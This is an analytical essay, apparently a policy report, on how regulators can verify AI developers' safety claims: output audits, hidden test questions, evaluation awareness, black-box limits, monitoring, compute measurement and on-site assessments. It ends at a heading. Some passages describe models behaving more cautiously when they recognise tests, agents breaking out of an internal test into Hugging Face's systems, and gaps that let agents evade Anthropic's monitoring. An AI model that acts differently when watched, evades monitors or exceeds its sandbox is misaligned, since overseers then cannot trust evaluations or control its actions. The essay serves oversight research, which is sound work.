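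When the company alters so few answers, each added check question raises the chance of detection only slightly. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching two altered answers among 400, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the questions, and would then have little need for the audit.

Chatbots are harder to check because they can give different answers to the same question even when the developer isn't cheating. A single mismatch proves little unless the question has only one acceptable answer. For open-ended questions, the auditor would have to collect several answers from each interface and compare the two samples, as in Gao and colleagues' test.

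### Hiding the real questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer far more questions than the auditor will use, without letting it know which ones count. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, and the company records its answer to every one.
2. The company commits to these answers with a cryptographic digest, a short code that would expose any later change.
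3. The auditor draws a random sample of the cases and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.

In the third step, the auditor sends an encrypted request. The company's computer combines it mathematically with the whole table of answers and returns an encrypted result that only she can read. The company can't tell which answers she retrieved, and she learns nothing about the rest. Godinot and colleagues measured retrieval times of about a millisecond for a small table and under four seconds for an eight-gigabyte one.

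An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the company's true gap is 6. The full set has 2,000 cases, split equally between the two groups, and the auditor will draw 400 at random. The company can reduce the gap in the full set to exactly 5 points by changing 10 answers. That is only 0.5 per cent of the answers, so her check questions are no more likely to catch the change than before. But the gap in her sample would exceed 5 points about half the time, and the company would then fail.

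To improve its chances, the company could remove the whole gap by changing 60 answers, or 3 per cent. The auditor's 20 check questions would then reveal the changes about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the ordinary audit. If the system approves about half of all applicants, the company would still fail about a quarter of the time because of chance variation in the sample. Hiding the questions therefore forces the company either to accept a serious risk of failing or to change more answers, which is easier to detect.

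Godinot and colleagues simulated this with classifiers trained on three public datasets, using an audit sample half the size of the full set and a *q* of 0.8. The simulated company wanted to hide half of its gap. The table gives three of their seven settings.

| Dataset and groups compared | Answers altered: ordinary audit | Answers altered: hidden questions | Caught with 20 checks: ordinary → hidden | Caught with 50 checks: ordinary → hidden |
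|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 9% → 17% | 20% → 36% |
| COMPAS (predictions of reoffending), by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 37% → 60% | 68% → 90% |
| HateDay (hate speech on Twitter), by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 0.6% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 2.8% |

Hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. This was useful for COMPAS, where the company had a large gap to hide, but nearly useless for HateDay, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the data. The improvement may also be somewhat overstated, because the numbers in the hidden-question column match those for a company that removes its entire gap, and one willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer answers.

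The company also knows all 2,000 cases in the example, though not which 400 count. It can prepare good answers to all of them and treat its real customers as before. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this and call the protocol a proof of concept. The protocol's value depends heavily on the check questions and on how well the full set represents real use.

### Why some reference data must stay private

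Checking a company's answers against a public dataset of correct ones gives an auditor no protection against false answers if the company knows which dataset the auditor is using. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

The auditor accepts a set of answers as honest if it is close enough to her reference data, and as fair if it treats the groups equally. Some sets of answers must meet both conditions, since otherwise she could fail the company without an audit. A company that knows the reference data can find such a set and submit it, whatever its real system does.

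Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore recommend that the auditor collect her own labelled data and keep them private. A company that doesn't know her labels may move its answers too far from them when trying to look fair, which gives her a chance to detect the manipulation. For the chatbot test, the examiner could still use a public collection of questions to get a comparable score, then check whether the chatbot scores similarly on a few hundred unpublished questions. She would have to replace the unpublished questions after using them, because the company can store everything she sends.

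A company can also behave well during the audit and change its system afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied a company that keeps its answers to the audited questions the same but may change all the others. If its model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the auditor can do no better than choosing questions at random. Their proof covers yes-or-no classifiers, but large language models are very flexible too. An auditor who returns later should therefore ask new random questions, since the company may have kept only its answers to the old ones the same.

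### When the model itself recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Clues may include an oddly tidy set of files, an implausible company name or a question from a well-known benchmark. If the model then behaves more cautiously than it would with a customer, the examiner gets a misleading result even if the company is honest.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. The models tested are now more than a year old, so current models may score differently.

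A model that scores highly on recognising tests may still behave the same way in them as it does in use, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been within the limit. The examiner needs to measure any difference in behaviour, which she can do by running two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and the other with realistic files, names and dates.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 of 300 runs of a test that is obviously a test, and in 12 of 300 runs of a realistic version. If the true failure rates were the same, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The regulator should suspect that the signs of testing changed the model's behaviour, and treat the lower failure rate as unreliable. She would still have to check that the realistic version wasn't a harder task.

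If the two versions give similar results, the regulator learns less, since the model may have recognised both as tests. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a remark such as "this looks like an evaluation" is useful evidence that the model noticed the test. But a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so a lack of such remarks doesn't show that it was unaware. Examining the model's internal processing might help, but it requires inside access.

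### How much random testing can miss

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly black-box testing can fail when a model misbehaves only under a hidden condition. The condition could be the model's judgement that nobody is testing it, or something more ordinary. In one of Srivastava's examples, developers tested a self-driving car almost entirely in dry weather and sold it to someone in a snowy region.

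Let ε (epsilon) be the probability that the condition arises in a test input, and δ (delta) the probability that it arises in real use. Whenever the condition is absent, a safe model and an unsafe one give identical answers. An examiner who draws *m* test inputs at random meets the condition at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

If the condition arises in 1 in 100,000 test questions, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. The regulator needs about 300,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound.

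Srivastava then asks how accurately she can estimate the model's risk in use. Let *L* be the increase in average harm when the condition is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method she uses, her average error for either the safe model or the unsafe one will be at least:

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The formula comes from the case where none of her questions meets the condition, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case, she cannot tell the two models apart from their answers. If each model was equally likely at the start, any guess about which one she has will be wrong half the time. The true risks of the two models differ by at least δ*L*, so a guess on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half of that. Multiplying the two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

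Suppose the condition arises in 1 per cent of real use and always causes the maximum harm, so δ is 0.01 and *L* is 1. After 10,000 questions with ε at 1 in 100,000, the minimum average error is about 0.0023. That is almost a quarter of the difference she wants to measure, since the safe model's risk is zero and the unsafe model's is 0.01.

An examiner doesn't have to choose her questions at random. If she suspects that snow is a problem, she can test the car in snow. Srivastava also considers an examiner who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and finds a minimum worst-case error of:

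(ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε)

This formula is much less alarming than it looks, because it has ε where the earlier one has δ. With the same numbers, it guarantees an error of only about 0.000002. The error is this small because Srivastava spreads the hidden condition so evenly that it is as rare in real use as in the tests. To make a condition common in use but practically impossible for a careful examiner to find, he has to assume that the model contains a cryptographic lock to which only its users have the key.

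The paper is a single-author preprint about worst cases. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical models contain such hidden conditions. In the main results, he assumes that an unsafe model gives no sign of being unsafe until the condition arises, but a real model may well give some sign. The proof of a separate result, about probing a model's internals, still contains an abandoned calculation, so other researchers should check the preprint before a regulator relies on its more complicated theorems. The bound for random questions is easier to trust because the argument for it takes only a few lines.

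### What monitoring after release adds

Srivastava lists monitoring in use among the safeguards that can make up for the limits of testing. It helps because the hidden condition appears in a random sample of real conversations at its rate in real use, δ, rather than its rate in testing, ε. If the condition arises in 1 per cent of real use, 300 randomly chosen conversations have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. The examiner needed about 300,000 test questions for the same chance.

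Monitoring can also reveal a mismatch without identifying its cause. Suppose the examiner's test put the chatbot's failure rate below 1 per cent, but people who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations of the same kind find 30 failures, a rate of 3 per cent. The test was a poor guide to real use. The company may have changed the model, given the examiner special treatment or released a model that recognises tests, or her questions may have been too easy. She can investigate each explanation in turn.

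But the sample has to be random, because complaints and screenshots are a poor guide to how common a fault is. People who benefit from a failure, such as those who got help with a cyberattack, won't report it.

The company also holds the conversations, which are often private, and a company willing to alter audit answers could remove unfavourable conversations from a sample. When the AI Office asked companies in August how they monitor their models after release, useful answers would have included who chooses the sample, how many conversations they read, and how often their monitoring software misses a failure. An outside reviewer could estimate how often the software misses violations by sending known ones through ordinary accounts and counting how many it flags.

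Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. A regulator may reasonably accept a few conversations in which a chatbot claims to be human in order to measure how often this happens. But if a model might help someone release a pathogen, a single undetected case could be a catastrophe, so the company still has to look before deployment for the conditions under which the model would help.

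## Judging work that has both permitted and prohibited uses

Even after an examiner has confirmed that a company's model behaves the same way for her as for everyone else, she may read exactly what it did in a conversation and still not know whether the work was allowed. For example, the model might find a flaw in a web server's software and write a program that breaks in through it. The user may own the server and want to repair it, or may be planning to steal from its owner. The model's answer could be identical in both cases.

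Dual-use work has methods or results that serve both a permitted and a prohibited purpose. If a rule depends on the purpose, an output that is about equally likely under either one has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is weak evidence of whether the developer complied.

### Security, biology and AI research

| Work | What an observer would see if it is permitted | What an observer would see if it is prohibited | Where the two look alike |
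|---|---|---|---|
| Security research | The researcher tells the software's maker about the flaw, and a repair follows | Someone uses the program on other people's systems, or sells it to a criminal | Finding the flaw, writing the program and trying it on a private copy of the software |
| Biological research | Quantities that fit the stated experiments, and results that lead to vaccines or treatments | Unexplained quantities, work on spreading the organism, and false accounts of the project | Growing the organism and studying how it infects people and resists treatment |
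| AI research, under a rule that limits gains in capability | Results go into tests, safeguards and published safety findings | Results go into training a more capable model | Experiments on the same chips, by the same staff, often with the same methods |

In security research, the difference between permitted and prohibited use often appears only after the model has finished its part. A defender needs a working attack program to prove that a flaw is real and to check that the repair works. An examiner who searches the conversation for a real target's address may not find one, because an attacker can practise on a private copy and add the address later. In AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra, the attacks were violations because their targets were outside the exercise, and the same technique would have been part of the assigned work if used on a listed target.

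The main treaty on biological weapons bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether an agent is allowed depends on its purpose. An inspector can therefore learn more from the quantity of an agent than from the identity of the organism. A similar problem arises when AI developers test their own models. To keep a promise to test for weapons knowledge, a company may ask its model hundreds of questions about making weapons. A regulator who found these questions in the company's logs would need the test plan to know whether they came from a safety test or from someone seeking help with a weapon.

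AI research is harder still to judge, because one project can serve both purposes at once. A method that makes a model follow instructions more accurately makes it both safer and more commercially valuable. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and tries to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A system that can do this can reproduce a paper on detecting deception as well as one on faster training. In the other two fields, a full and honest account from the researchers would usually settle what the work was for. AI researchers could truthfully say that their work served both purposes, so a rule against capability research would have to specify how to treat such work.

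### Example: reviewing 10,000 projects

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator reviews 10,000 dual-use projects, of which 1 per cent are prohibited. Her reviewers catch 80 per cent of the prohibited projects and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the permitted ones.

| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
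| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, or about 14 per cent. The review is reasonably good, since a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16, but prohibited projects are so rare that mistaken flags outnumber correct ones, as they did with the automated grader. A company with 100 permitted projects would receive about five flags without having done anything wrong.

A second review of the flagged projects helps much less when both teams tend to make the same mistakes. If the second team had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 89 flags would remain and 64 of them, or 72 per cent, would be correct. But reviewers of dual-use work tend to flag a permitted project because it looks like a prohibited one, and it will look the same to the second team. If that team clears only half of the wrongly flagged projects, about 312 flags remain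 and only 21 per cent are correct. The regulator would do better to get a different kind of evidence, such as who received the results, than a second opinion on the same evidence.

She can also review only projects that are more likely to be prohibited, such as those that employees have complained about. If 10 per cent of these were prohibited, 800 of 1,250 flags would be correct, or 64 per cent.

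The 20 prohibited projects that the reviewers missed may matter more than the 495 false flags. If a missed project could lead to a pandemic, the regulator may reasonably accept more false flags to catch more violations, provided a flag leads to questions before any penalty.

### Dual use in arms control

Governments have the same difficulty when they negotiate arms treaties, because almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties of a technology to explain why some of these treaties succeed and others fail.

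They call the first property distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how differently people develop it for each use, how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. An observer can tell a battleship from a cargo ship by its heavy guns and armour. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an observer can't easily tell which it is doing.

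The other property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is widely used, inspectors checking one use will see many others. Inspecting a drone factory for banned armed drones could reveal the power system of a valuable commercial model, or show an enemy which factories to bomb in a war.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits without on-site inspection | Warships between the world wars: states agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence |
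| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone", because verification there requires close inspection, which reveals too much. They graded 24 technologies, some of which moved between cells over time, giving 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider flawed because of its major verification problems.

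A technology can become easier to check, as rockets did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could then tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the differences between the rockets.

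In the 1970s, spacecraft became better at approaching and docking with each other. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to be included on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans said they wouldn't use it as a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed for inspection could create "an unacceptable risk".

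### How much inspection an agreement can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this conflict mathematically. One state could secretly arm, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, which sets a lower limit on openness. It also can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement, which sets an upper limit. An agreement is possible only if the lower limit is below the upper one.

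The lower limit comes from comparing what a cheat expects to lose with what it expects to gain. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, cheating doesn't pay if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the agreement, which the cheat could lose. *G* is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The cheat loses *S* whether it succeeds or is caught, because in the model everyone learns of a success.

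To apply this to AI, suppose a company has agreed not to do a certain kind of research, with invented values of 100 for *S*, 400 for *G* and 5 for *k*. If secret research has a 10 per cent chance of success each period, the monitor needs at least a 28 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the monitor needs at least a 69 per cent chance. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would expose secrets the company has to protect. The agreement would then work when the chance of success is 10 per cent, but not when it is 20 per cent. So if AI speeds up AI research, an agreement to restrain that research would need more inspection.

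How much inspection a state can accept depends on which other secrets it keeps in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban that allows production but forbids turning the material into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. To check the weapons ban, they might have to visit many military bases, where they would see much that is unrelated to the ban.

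Iraq's conduct before the 2003 war shows the risk of reading too much into a refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow its government. Iraq therefore had reason to obstruct inspections whether or not it had hidden weapons, so the obstruction was weaker evidence of such weapons than it seemed.

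### How far the theory applies to AI developers

Permitted and prohibited AI research are hard to tell apart. Safety and capability teams can use the same chips, code and staff, and a company can convert a computing cluster from one use to the other by running different software. Vaynman and Volpe expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike too, with any signs of their use hidden in the source code. They also expect AI to spread through both the armed forces and the economy, and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

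That conclusion goes further than their evidence. AI isn't among the 24 technologies because they left out technologies that only enhance or support other weapons. They also did the grading themselves, and five cases in the dead zone are a small basis for a forecast about a very different technology.

A domestic regulator also has advantages that a rival state lacks. She doesn't need the company's consent if the law gives her access, and she has no competing product to improve with what she learns. The company's main worry is that its secrets will reach someone with a competing product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that evaluators working inside a company may accidentally see sensitive information. It suggests supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them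 wait before joining a competitor. These measures raise the upper limit on inspection without making a breach harder to detect.

Charnock and colleagues also say that companies may fear evaluators will uncover improprieties. This objection differs from the one in Coe and Vaynman's model, where even a compliant state has something to lose from inspection. A company that objects because inspectors might find violations is objecting to enforcement. A regulator should ask which secrets the company wants to protect and whether it would accept an inspection designed to avoid exposing them.

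The theory applies much more directly to agreements between countries. If American and Chinese companies both promised to limit their research, each government would want to check the other side's companies but would fear what foreign inspectors might learn about its own. Neither could order the other to open its data centres.

Developers could also make restricted research easier to recognise, as happened with rockets, for example by giving it its own building, staff and computing cluster. Inspectors could then check that cluster closely and see much less of everything else. They would still need some assurance that the developer wasn't doing the same research elsewhere.

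Vaynman and Volpe also suggest escaping the dead zone by regulating how people use a technology rather than who has it. For AI, this would mean punishing a computer break-in rather than judging the research behind it. Investigators would no longer have to guess an ambiguous project's purpose, but they could act only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable for a stolen password but not for an engineered disease.

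### Models that the public never sees

Outsiders can't see the outputs of a model that a company uses only internally, unless something goes wrong. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left evidence outside OpenAI. If the agents had stayed inside the test environment, outsiders might never have heard of them.

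Outside testing has done little to fill this gap. Charnock and colleagues report that most third-party evaluations have tested versions of a model through an API, without access to the internal systems in which the developer uses it. Developers are using their most capable models to automate parts of their own research. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. California officials get some information from regular summaries of internal-use risks, but the developers write them.

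Outsiders can't safely treat a lack of new products as evidence that a company has slowed its research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If a company released nothing for six months, customers couldn't tell from its products whether it had stopped the research or kept the results for itself.

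Access restrictions also limit what an examiner can observe. OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features for approved users, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. An examiner with an ordinary account can test how reliably the public version refuses, but she can't see what the restricted version does for approved users or how often they misuse it.

Approved users do see those outputs, but OpenAI chooses these users, and they may avoid criticising it for fear of losing access. Each user also sees only its own work. If two approved security firms ask for the same attack program and one of them has a dishonest employee, neither the model's answers nor the other firm's experience will reveal this.

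When a company restricts access, it judges who is asking instead of what each request is for. This is easier to judge, and the company can check a user's identity and employer before it switches the features on. A regulator who can't see the outputs could examine those checks instead. She could ask how many applicants OpenAI refused, what would make it withdraw access, and whether it has ever done so. She would need an approved account or records from OpenAI to learn how the restricted version behaves.

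### What would count as breaking a promise to slow down

Proposals to pace AI development, or control how fast companies make their models more capable, combine these problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In late July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In the text quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

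The signatories say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. A company would therefore have a strong reason to cheat on an agreement to slow down, since it could gain most while its competitors complied. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *G* would be large.

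In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under the plan, companies can continue training and technical progress, but they must take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators must confirm that they did. A company could therefore start a huge training run the day after signing up without breaking its commitment. But investigators can't test whether a company took "adequate time" until somebody specifies how long that is, or what the company must finish first.

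By November the proposals had become somewhat more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These limits could become quite different claims, and each would need its own evidence. Three invented examples show the range:

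- "Between January and June 2027, the company used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train new models." A monitor would need measurements from the data centres.
- "The company did not begin training the next model until outside evaluators had approved the safeguards on the last one." She would need two reliable dates.
- "A person approved every change that AI agents made to the next model's training." She would need a complete record of the changes and approvals.

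Each of these claims relies on a proxy, something easier to observe than a project's purpose, so nobody has to decide whether the project was "really" safety research. But a company may be able to satisfy the proxy while defeating the aim of the agreement.

| Proxy | What a monitor could measure | How a company could look compliant while speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Number of chips, energy use and location | Rent capacity in another country, or find methods that achieve more with the same chips |
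| Allocation of computing power | The split between training models and running them | Describe capability research as safety research, or have AI agents do more of it |
| Staffing | Number of people in safety and capability teams | Rename teams, or replace researchers with AI agents |
| Release dates | Time between public models | Keep new models inside the company |

### What measurements of computing power can show

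Computing power is the most promising of these proxies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that frontier training needs large, detectable data centres, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board says it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference (running a finished model).

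The Board estimates that the computing power used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Suppose a company promised to slow this to a doubling every year. After one month, its use of computing power would have grown by about 6 per cent if it kept the promise and 12 per cent if it didn't, so a monitor whose measurements could be off by 10 per cent couldn't tell whether it had complied. After a year, its use would have either doubled or quadrupled, and the monitor could easily tell the difference. Such measurements are therefore better at detecting long breaches than short ones.

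The allocation figures have a serious gap. AI agents that do research use models that are already trained, so their work counts as inference, just like a chatbot's answers to customers. A company could halve its training, give the spare chips to thousands of research agents, and report the shift from training to inference that a monitor hoped to see. The figures also don't distinguish training a model to be more honest from training it to be better at hacking.

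Monitors could fit data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and devices that measure traffic between chips. The Board says these could show how much energy the chips use and how they communicate over time, but not what they are computing. More advanced chips might one day verify any property of a computation without revealing the rest. The most optimistic estimate in the brief is that producing such hardware at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic experts consider it impossible.

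In the meantime, the Board suggests starting with self-reporting and with cryptographic audit trails, which are difficult to falsify later. It also describes a system where developers announce large training runs in advance, and companies that rent out computing power check for this notice before granting access. This should work best for developers that rent their chips, because a developer with its own data centres would be checking itself. A developer could also avoid the system by renting capacity in a country that hadn't joined.

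### Staffing and self-rated research

Staffing figures are easy to collect but harder to interpret. If a company reports that it has moved 100 engineers from capability to safety research, an investigator can check their job titles, but the engineers may still be working on methods that advance both. The figures will also become less informative as AI agents take over more of the work, since a company could shrink its capability team and still speed up its capability research.

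Anthropic has published a measure intended to track this change. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. The disclosure is useful because outsiders can't measure this themselves. But it isn't independent proof, since Anthropic defined the categories, supplied the projects and used its own models to rate them. If the models tend to exaggerate their own contribution, every month's figure could be too high.

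Anthropic also has an interest in the result. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A high figure may impress investors with what Claude can do. If a law set a speed limit at, say, 30 per cent, the company would have a reason to report a low figure. Neither incentive shows that the published figure is wrong, but an investigator couldn't rely on that figure to establish compliance.

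Outside evaluators could check the index by rating a random sample of projects without seeing Anthropic's scores. Suppose they rated 200 projects and judged that Claude led 40 per cent of them. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large from Anthropic's 26 per cent, so either the two groups understood "leads" differently or Anthropic's ratings were too low. The evaluators would need a complete list of projects to sample from, which only Anthropic could provide. They would also need to record what each project was for, because a rise in the index could mean that Claude was designing the next model or that it was running most of the safety tests.

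## Moving from outputs to records, staff and on-site access

An examiner should stop testing a model's outputs when more answers couldn't change her conclusion. Outputs can't show whether a safety committee met before a launch, so she has no reason to test them for that claim. If she suspects that the company or the model treats her questions differently from other people's, she may have reason to stop after a few hundred questions. If the company uses the model only internally, she may have no outputs to test.

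A regulator's next request should depend on what she still doesn't know. To find out whether a review took place, she needs a dated record and perhaps an interview; the model's weights would be useless. If she thinks the model is hiding an ability, the weights could help a great deal, but the committee's minutes probably wouldn't. A narrow request is also harder for a company to refuse.

### What each level of access can settle

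In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for giving auditors access to more than a model's outputs. "White-box" access lets an examiner inspect the model's weights and internal activity, so she can calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden ability appears. "Grey-box" access gives her only part of this, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documents and internal test results surrounding the model.

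| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company says it decided, and when | Whether staff carried out the decision |
| Logs | Whether a recorded event took place, such as a test or an approval | Events that nobody logged, and entries that somebody altered |
| Model weights, including versions saved during training | Whether the model has abilities it doesn't normally show, and how its behaviour changed | What the company knew about this and did in response |
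| Code and settings | Whether a safeguard exists and which systems it covers | Whether anyone acts on its warnings |
| Interviews | Why staff made a decision, and where to find the records | Anything staff don't know or won't discuss |
| Presence on site | Whether everyday practice matches the documents | Whatever happens after the visit or outside its agreed scope |

Versions of a model saved during training can reveal changes that the finished model doesn't. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, whose rate of mentioning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. An examiner with only the released model couldn't have seen this rise or traced it to a particular part of the training.

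Since 2024, developers have come to rely on AI agents for much of their own work, so an examiner now needs to understand the company's internal systems as well as its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Some of the worst risks may arise inside the company long before release. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do such evaluations itself, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the argument. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release.

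### What the European Commission may demand

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how the Commission will examine a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act. In its decision, the Commission must specify the access it wants, the technical means and the deadline. It may also set minimum technical requirements, including speed, so a company can't comply by providing an interface too slow to test properly.

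The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include the model's weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. The Commission may ask for everything the provider's own employees can access, or more. But the regulation doesn't mention interviews with staff, so it is much less clear how the Commission can question the people who approved the model.

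The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluation, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This would make it harder for the provider to learn the examiners' questions and prepare for the next visit. But if the model still runs on the provider's machines, the examiners need a way to confirm that the logging is off.

The Commission may have outside experts carry out the evaluation. It can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or use a procedure under the EU's financial rules. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Excluding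 everyone with such a contract might leave the Commission with few candidates, because many people who can do this work learned it by testing models for developers.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

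Before the Commission fines a provider, the provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the company. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a provisional finding of infringement.

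### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

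The exercise was a pilot meant to find weaknesses before they caused harm, and METR reported several new ones. According to Charnock and colleagues, one flaw could make the system misidentify agents' activity and become much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitoring also missed some subordinate agents' work altogether. An outsider with an API account could hardly have found either problem.

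One person examined a subset of the systems, and the published account doesn't mention any test of whether staff reviewed the monitoring system's warnings in time. The findings therefore show that the monitoring had gaps, but not how often agents had misbehaved unnoticed. They will also go out of date, because Anthropic keeps changing its agents and the monitoring system.

### The Hugging Face incident and six days at OpenAI

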